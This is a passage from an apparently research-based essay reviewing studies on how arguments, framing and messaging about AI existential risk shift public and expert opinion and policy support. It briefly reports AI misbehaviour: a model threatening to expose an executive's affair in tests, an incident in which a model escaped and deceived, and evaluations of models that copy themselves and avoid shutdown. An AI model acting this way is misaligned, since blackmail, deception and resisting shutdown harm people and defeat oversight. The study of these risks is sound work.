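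At Harvard, people also heard counterarguments, yet nearly five times as many moved up as down. The most obvious difference from the polls is that when Kestin raised an objection, Soares, an expert who had written a book on the subject, explained why it didn't reassure him. In the polls, the objections came last and nobody replied to them, so readers may have assumed there was no reply.

The balance between argument and objections also differed. Soares spoke for 13 minutes before any objection came up, whereas each argument in the polls was a few sentences long and the objections could be just as long. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the danger, and may have listened to the objections less generously than survey participants would. The demand effect probably pushed the two groups in different directions. Disagreeing with a speaker in person feels impolite,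 but a participant who reads an argument followed by two objections might well guess that the researcher wants them to be sceptical.

All of this is guesswork, because neither study tested it. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read an argument alone, the argument with objections, or the argument with objections and replies. If estimates fell with the objections and recovered with the replies, that would suggest people were following the exchange rather than reacting to the last thing they read, though a fourth group would have to see the objections first to confirm this. The commenter who was embarrassed for humanity also suggested adding replies, hoping they would cancel the effect of an objection's "mere existence" and give readers a richer understanding of the argument.

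Anders's harshest critic had complained that his lessons were one-sided. These polls suggest why someone who wants to raise concern might be tempted to leave out counterarguments, but students haven't learned very much if their concern fades once they hear an objection.

### Do the unworried just not know the arguments?

Many people who work on AI safety suspect that sceptics have never looked into the subject properly. Severin Field tested this among AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. Most were academics.

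Field found that 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the chess-playing AGI that needs a generator, or had heard only the name. (Another 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, which his abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

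Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. That may be true, but the correlation between familiarity and scepticism is weak and has other possible causes. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

About ten of the 111 were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through a fellowship in the subject. Their average agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics. Safety researchers know the field's vocabulary, and many presumably chose the work because they were already worried. A handful of them could produce much of the correlation even if learning the terms had never changed anyone's mind.

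People can also know an argument without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, and many who agreed can't have known the term.

The pattern also doesn't appear in every study. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and estimates before the talk. After the talk they found one in the opposite direction, with the least familiar people giving the highest estimates.

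Field's small experiment could test what would happen if the unworried experts read more, which a correlation can't show. A computer randomly assigned each expert one of four readings, which barely changed their views. The readings were the excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI. The *WIRED* article served as a control because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

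The experts reacted to all four texts in much the same way, which counts against the theory that they only need to hear the arguments but doesn't refute it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. A few pages may also be too little to change how someone has thought about AI for years.

Field suggests that people may be defensive about their beliefs, but some of his respondents gave reasons for resisting. One objected to a reading that extrapolated from a trend, and pointed out that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually imply transistors smaller than physics allows. That expert engaged with the argument and rejected it, but a table of changed answers wouldn't distinguish them from someone who hadn't read it.

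### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time in a 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) discussed threats to humanity for four months. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

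In July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough to absorb them. The institute had already held a second debate, on AI alone, that April and May. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in detail.

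The study involved eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The sceptics also questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours, compared with about three minutes for Wilson's participants.

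At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned participants' median had fallen to 20%.

Even the five-point drop was mostly not due to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited the response of governments and the public, since the debate took place during the excitement after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason. Without a control group, Rosenberg and colleagues cannot say how much the estimates would have changed over the two months without the debate.

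The sceptics' estimates shifted even less clearly. Five raised theirs because they had changed their minds, a sixth did so to correct an earlier typo, and four lowered theirs. The group's median estimate rose slightly, while its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The sceptics were not a typical group, so the result doesn't show that informed people don't respond to reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament, where they had already had months to hear the other side. Anyone those arguments had persuaded was therefore excluded from the sceptical group. The concerned group included researchers who worked on AI safety. Choosing participants this way was useful for finding out why thoughtful people disagree, but it was a poor way to measure how easily the average person changes their mind.

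Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain much of the disagreement either, because each group could summarize it well. The groups also agreed on more of the argument than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

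Some sceptics also found small probabilities alarming. One saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance that 60% of people die differently from a 25% chance. That person's P(doom) was almost as far as possible from the concerned group's, but they did not disagree with the group about the stakes.

The two groups differed in what they accepted as a good reason. The concerned were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future, and started from how slowly the world usually changes. They said they would change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in practice. If they are right about themselves, another well-written essay would do little to persuade them, but that would not make them closed-minded.

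Even a demonstration of dangerous capabilities might not bring the groups much closer. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5.

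Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement in the earlier tournament would be puzzling if participants had been sifting the evidence methodically, but makes sense if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Nobody will be able to check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so forecasters risk little embarrassment. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

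In the second debate, both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants trust their peers' judgement and would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it could also be conformity.

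## How the danger is described and whether concern becomes support for policy

The sceptics in the eight-week debate said that a demonstration would move them more than an argument. Most people get neither a demonstration nor eight weeks of argument. They see a headline, a short article or a campaign message, and its writer has chosen whether to talk about killer robots or lost jobs, and about next year or 2060. When the way a subject is described changes people's answers, researchers call the change a framing effect. Campaigners look for descriptions that raise concern, hoping that concerned people will also demand stricter rules for AI companies. There is better evidence that framing changes people's answers than that raising concern leads them to demand stricter rules.

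### Frightening articles and human-like words

In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans one of two mock news articles about AI, each about 400 words long. The positive article described better diagnoses, safer streets and lessons tailored to each child. The negative one covered the same subjects, but described students who might never learn to write and who spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

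Everyone then rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. Readers of the gloomy article gave ratings 0.80 points more negative than the control group's, and readers of the cheerful one gave ratings 0.40 points more positive. The 0.80-point shift is 13% of the scale's range, more than twice the proportional shift among readers of Scott Alexander's long essays. But most of Alexander's readers already knew the debate, and the questions in this study were about the subjects the article had just covered.

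Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points among readers of the gloomy article, about a quarter as much as their view of AI's effects had changed. Their faith in science to solve problems fell by about the same amount, 0.22 points. The cheerful article did not detectably lower support for regulation, but *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that telling Americans about AI's benefits for the environment lowered their support for regulation.

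The 2024 results apply only to people who were willing to read. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which left 829 and 877 people in the two article groups, compared with 1,330 in the control group, which had no article to read. If the three groups started out equal in size, the results leave out more than a third of the people who were given an article.

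Neither article was about extinction. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, mentioned it in one sentence, which said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read this sentence, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence about social progress and 58% of those who read neither. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, which made no difference. A still picture is weaker than the *Terminator 2* clips that Anders showed his students, but this finding gives some reason to doubt that the clips contributed much to his results.

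Critics of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to machines, fear that it gives people a false idea of what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes opinions. The researchers paid Americans with no training in computer science to read seven or eight pages about AI and answer questions before and after. Some read about language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Each text had an anthropomorphic version and a plainer one. Where the first said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

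A separate group read a packet that Hou and colleagues called Doomsday. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on tests in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

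The human-like wording made little difference. On twelve of thirteen measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and on the last it was inconclusive. By contrast, readers of the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, even though much of the packet was about it.

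### What a Bayes factor tells you

Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The researcher calculates the first probability by averaging over all the effect sizes that seemed possible beforehand. The more cautious ratio for the Harvard audience, about 590 to 1, uses this average.

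For confidence in safety testing, the Doomsday packet's Bayes factor in favor of a change was about 37. How probable a change now is depends on how likely the reader thought it beforehand. Someone who had thought a change as likely as no change should now consider it 37 times as likely, a probability of 97%. Someone who had thought it ten times less likely should now put the odds at 3.7 to 1 (1/10 × 37), a probability of 79%.

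Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can also provide evidence of no effect. For the question of whether AI will replace human workers, the data were seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one. A factor close to 1 means the data were about equally probable under both hypotheses, and by a common convention anything between 1/3 and 3 counts as inconclusive. The loss-of-control result was inconclusive, so it isn't evidence that the packet failed to make people fear losing control.

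The Bayes factor for AI's impact on society was 147,324, which is strong evidence of a shift but doesn't measure its size. A tiny shift could produce a factor that large in a big enough sample, but this sample had only 97 readers, so the shift was probably substantial.

The Doomsday results have a weakness that no Bayes factor can correct. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society's prospects before and after the reading, but they used different questions each time for loss of control and safety testing, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the later questions on testing were more likely to produce doubtful answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. This problem largely cancels out when Hou and colleagues compare the two styles of wording, since both groups answered the same questions. The Doomsday analysis has no such comparison,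 so its result for society's prospects is more trustworthy than the one for safety testing.

Doomsday readers also used more human-like words when they later described a conversation with a chatbot, possibly because of the packet. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, slightly lower than another that they call weak.

They conclude that the substance of a text probably matters more than its style. That seems right for neutral explanations of how AI works, whose wording they varied, but arguments about AGI may be different. Dvd's students dismissed the danger partly because they thought AI doesn't want anything. A writer could tell them that an AI would want to stay switched on, or that companies may train systems whose outputs happen to prevent a shutdown. The second description might avoid the students' objection, but participants in this experiment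 read neither.

### Victims, stories and dates

In Tabi Ward's experiment, people rated stories about a single victim as more vivid than stories with statistics. In the researchers' analysis, this difference in vividness accounted for the single-victim stories' slightly larger effect on concern. The analysis can't prove that vividness was the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned which stories people read, not how vivid they found them. A story about one person may also be easier to follow.

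This method is hard to apply to extinction, which has had no victims yet and would have billions. Using an imagined victim may get around this problem. The most compelling story in the experiment was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only story set in the future, while the others came from news reports. However, a murder with a nerve agent is far easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

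A writer can also describe how a danger would affect the reader personally. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI-based program that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a distant problem affects them. Its two experiments were about cuts to science funding, where participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist, and a cyberattack on satellites, so neither was about AI risk.

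People who had written about themselves felt closer to both subjects than people who had read an expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ from each other.) But attitudes to policy became more favorable by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. The effect on attitudes to science funding was too small to rule out chance when the comparison group was people who had used the program to write about something unrelated.

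Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. The first experiment measured attitudes with two items and the second with seven sliders, which they chose partly so that people who already supported the policy could still show an increase. This difference may explain some of the gap. Still, equally successful attempts to make a danger feel close led to very different amounts of support for addressing it.

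Giving a date is another way to make a danger seem closer. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", which could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no timeline.

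Taken together, the three groups given a date worried slightly more about losing work to technology, but only the 2060 group's rise was statistically significant on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. That is possible, but with about 610 people in each group, similar effects can easily be significant in one group and not in another. The safer interpretation is that reading any forecast raised worry a little and the year hardly mattered.

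Menon and Zhang's experiment barely changed views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation, but it also hardly raised worry. With the gloomy article, policy views moved about a quarter as much as other opinions. If the same is true here, a slight rise in worry would change policy views too little to notice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people become much more worried. It is still good evidence against relying on dates, at least for job losses.

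### Support without much worry

Many people already support regulation whether or not they are worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters. Among those aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those over 65. Yet 74% of the younger group wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 77% wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control of AI.

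The research firm Engagious found much the same in focus groups, reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and a requirement that companies report incidents. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

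This support depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute poll, between 59% and 78% favoured federal oversight across eight versions of the question. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while without regulation, users alone would be responsible for anything illegal. Only 8% chose this unappealing option.

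Questions about stopping AI development vary even more. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, reports strong support in Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Other pollsters have offered different alternatives:

| Poll | What people could support | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause in development | 64% |
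| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | A pause in AI development | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same temporary ban, rather than mandatory standards | 21% |

The two figures for the temporary ban, 63% and 21%, come from the same voters on the same days. About two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation must have preferred something milder. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure, and a researcher who wants to know whether a lesson raised support for a pause has to decide which alternative to offer respondents.

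Agreeing with a single statement is even less demanding than choosing between options. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards. The format probably explains much of the difference, since it is easy to agree with a sensible-sounding statement when no alternative is offered. People may also mean different things by "control". Someone whose employer has just brought in AI might feel they have already lost control of it, without ever having thought about superintelligence.

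If 86% of voters already want an off switch, a lesson on AGI risk can't raise that number much. It might do more to make AI a higher priority for voters, which matters because politicians can safely ignore a widely supported policy that hardly anyone votes on. Wilson describes AI safety as having public support without being a priority, and in Jain's poll most people who expected extinction did not list AI among their top two issues.

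Very few researchers have measured whether people act on their opinions. In a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded both people's opinions and whether they signed real Change.org petitions. The study was about automation and the economy, not catastrophe. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, but it is still better evidence of commitment than answering "strongly agree" in a survey.

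### The test that extinction lost

The closest thing to a test of whether messages about extinction lead people to act relies on people's own predictions. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The research came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

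Researchers wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants saw four random messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them call every message very important.

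Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk had the lowest average. This fits University of Zurich findings that people worry much more about AI's present risks than about future catastrophes. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when they call it the worst "across all demographics".

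The method can only rank messages against each other. The ranking could be the same if all 18 would have led people to protest or if none would have persuaded anyone to sign anything. The test therefore shows that people found the three messages about extinction less compelling than the others, but not that such messages fail to mobilise people.

The test also used only three messages per theme. With over a thousand participants, it measures the 18 individual messages precisely, but the six themes much less so. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Without it, people would have chosen the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. A weak message about extinction could have lowered the result for existential risk in the same way.

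Short messages may also work better for familiar dangers. People know what it means to lose a job, so a single sentence can bring to mind the fears they already have about it. The case for extinction risk has several steps that most people haven't heard, and Soares took 13 minutes to summarize them at Harvard. People who get a message without those steps don't learn the reasons for the conclusion they are being asked to act on.

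People's predictions about themselves may be wrong too. The jobs theme came first in a test of political action. In focus groups, however, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Fear of death, or disbelief?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. They say they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI. Their message test can still be compared with what each explanation predicts.

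One explanation for why existential risk did worse than some other themes is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to their existing beliefs. But the themes of weapons of mass destruction and children did better, even though they also brought up death. The children theme led focus groups to talk about teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Perhaps only the death of everyone is too much to think about, but the theory as described doesn't predict that difference.

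They discuss a case that is awkward for their argument, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered bombed cities. This is a reasonable point about personal experience, but it makes the film's effect even harder for terror management theory to explain, because if people avoid reminders of death, those memories should have put them off.

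Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three, and hardly anyone guesses so high. People who make this mistake about AI will find scenarios such as *AI 2027* unrealistic. The bias is well established, but the message test contained no question about growth. The bias should also weaken fears about jobs, which also depend on how fast AI improves, yet jobs came first in the test.

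The explanation that best fits the ranking is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. Most people have worked or know a child, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. However, messages about jobs and children appealed most to people over 65, many of whom no longer work, and people without children ranked messages about children second. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that people of grandparents' age are especially concerned about AI's effects on society. They may well be right, but if other people's jobs and children count as personal, it is hard to think of a ranking that would contradict the explanation.

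A simpler possibility is that many people don't believe the danger is real. Focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 suggest this. In July, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence of the risk of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

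A more believable threat persuaded people rather than making them more defensive, which suggests that avoidance of death was not the main obstacle. The sceptical forecasters in the eight-week debate had also asked for demonstrations, so the two groups may be more alike than they seem.

This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious reports no numbers, and focus groups are small. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some doubters more receptive. The same attack left dvd's students unimpressed because they thought the model had only followed instructions, whereas the script included the model's escape and deception. How people react to the same event apparently depends on which details the speaker includes.

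Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy. A milder version might have done better. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that only 18% of Americans disagreed that AI would bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress.

### Recruiting people with a different worry

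Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that would reduce the risk of extinction, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to win those rules. In their view, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same institutions against catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They concede that this might not happen, and that politicians could go no further than age limits for chatbots.

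One objection is that campaigners who worry mainly about extinction but talk only about jobs mislead their audience about their motives. Anders hid his opinion from his students for three sessions, but a national campaign would have to hide its leaders' views for years, while anyone could look up what they had written. Many of dvd's students already suspected companies of talking about extinction to distract from job losses, and they would probably be just as suspicious of campaigners who did the reverse. The objection is weaker against campaigners who worry about both, because they can mention jobs first and extinction second without hiding anything, even if extinction worries them more.

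The objection that the new supporters may want different policies is harder to answer. Dvd's students, for instance, wanted a pause in deploying AI but not in training it. If a campaign about jobs had mobilised them, it would have gained supporters for a policy that does nothing about the risk its leaders had in mind. A retraining programme would satisfy many people worried about work but wouldn't make a superintelligence any safer. There is more overlap on testing and audits, but testing whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers doesn't show whether a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

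The difference between mobilising people and informing them is even greater for a teacher. The researchers who compared victims with statistics gave an example of a message that isn't vivid enough. Someone asks an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells, and the listener has to work out why this could be dangerous. A reader objected that the example was meant to explain a technical problem, the difficulty of getting a very capable system to do one limited thing and nothing else, rather than to frighten anyone. The reader thought concern was a reasonable measure of success only when people had also understood something true. By that standard, the strawberry example could be the better lesson even if the nerve agent example raised concern by twice as much.

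Researchers cannot tell from a general question about concern whether people have become more worried about extinction or about other harms from AI. Suppose a class hears a talk about job losses and its average concern about AI rises from 5 to 7 out of 10. The organisers could report a large effect, even though no student had learned why anyone thinks AGI might cause extinction and the students' estimates of that risk might be unchanged.

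The best message also depends on what the communicator wants. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which aims to reduce bias and empower marginalised communities, advises against narratives of inevitable harm. Its recommendations come from research with 8,255 people, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Someone who wants to prevent extinction could still use the advice, because voters have no reason to support a policy against a catastrophe they think nobody can prevent.

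Engagious recommends a sequence that avoids some of the trouble. The speaker begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the attack on Hugging Face, then explains the possible catastrophes, and ends with specific policies. The audience still hears about the danger the speaker believes in, but after something they already care about. Engagious planned from the start to begin with present-day concerns, so its focus groups don't show how people would have reacted if the speaker had opened with extinction.

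## Polarisation, backlash and distraction

Engagious recommends a script that moves from lost jobs to extinction, which works only if an audience can worry about both. Many critics of AI warnings doubt that it can. Other people fear that talk of extinction will harden sceptics, divide political parties or leave listeners in despair. Each of these worries needs its own evidence:

| Worry | What would confirm it | What people could mistake for it |
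|---|---|---|
| Distraction | People who hear about catastrophe become less concerned about present harms than similar people who don't | People rank extinction above present harms |
| Backlash | A group that gets the message ends up less convinced than a similar group that doesn't | Some people lower their answers |
| Polarisation | The message widens the gap between two groups | The groups disagreed all along |
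| Distress or fatalism | People become more anxious or hopeless, or stop believing that anyone can help | People become more concerned |

A study can rule out one of these and leave the others open. A lecture could convince everyone equally and make them all miserable.

### The case that extinction is a distraction

When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, critics replied that other dangers were more urgent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the war in Ukraine had already made nuclear war an imminent threat. It added that if the signatories thought current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres. Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had asked people to focus on "problems of today".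 Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American, accused "AI doomers" of using junk science to draw the world's attention to a fantasy.

Even if present harms are more important, it doesn't follow that talk of extinction reduces the attention they get. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how it might in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders have limited time and money. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. If extinction from AI becomes one of them, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects on workers could get less attention.

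Richards and colleagues add that rules against one danger can make another worse. Limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent a system that nobody can control, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. They don't want research on existential risk to stop. They compare it to asteroid defence, which deals with a real danger but gets relatively little money because an impact is unlikely.

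Attention is limited, but time spent on AI extinction wouldn't necessarily come from other AI problems. It could also come from celebrity news, and Richards and colleagues themselves name climate change and migration as subjects that could lose attention. Reading about rogue AI might even make someone more curious about what AI is doing now.

The editors of *Nature* made a more political version of the argument in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their claim that doomsday stories encourage countries to race to develop AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

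The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a crude standard, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, and thinks the acceptable risk of AI killing everyone should be no higher. A P(doom) of 10% is a million times that rate.

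Richards and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Answering a similar objection, Price says that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument also doesn't need an infinite loss, since eight billion deaths are enough. But it does rely on those probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor think are too unreliable to guide policy. Price answers that experts often have to estimate risks by judgement, as engineers did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

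Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Many would agree that they should, but his main principle doesn't show that they can do so without a trade-off. If he is right about the stakes, some loss of attention to other problems could be justified. The two sides disagree about distraction partly because they disagree about how serious the danger is.

Swoboda and colleagues check whether politicians have neglected present harms. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also think ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than warnings of extinction do. They conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs exist. For instance,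 removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

These examples are good evidence that talk of extinction did not stop politicians from dealing with present harms. We can't tell from them whether there would have been more such laws without the extinction talk of 2023. One of the paper's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the laws themselves.

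### What headlines did to concern about present harms

Distraction is easier to test in individual people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all participants through Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

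Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks such as bias, or benefits. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question could mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

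Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, three or four results would look significant even if the headlines did nothing (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore also report corrected p-values, which make allowance for the number of tests. These are the effects of the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
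|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
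| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

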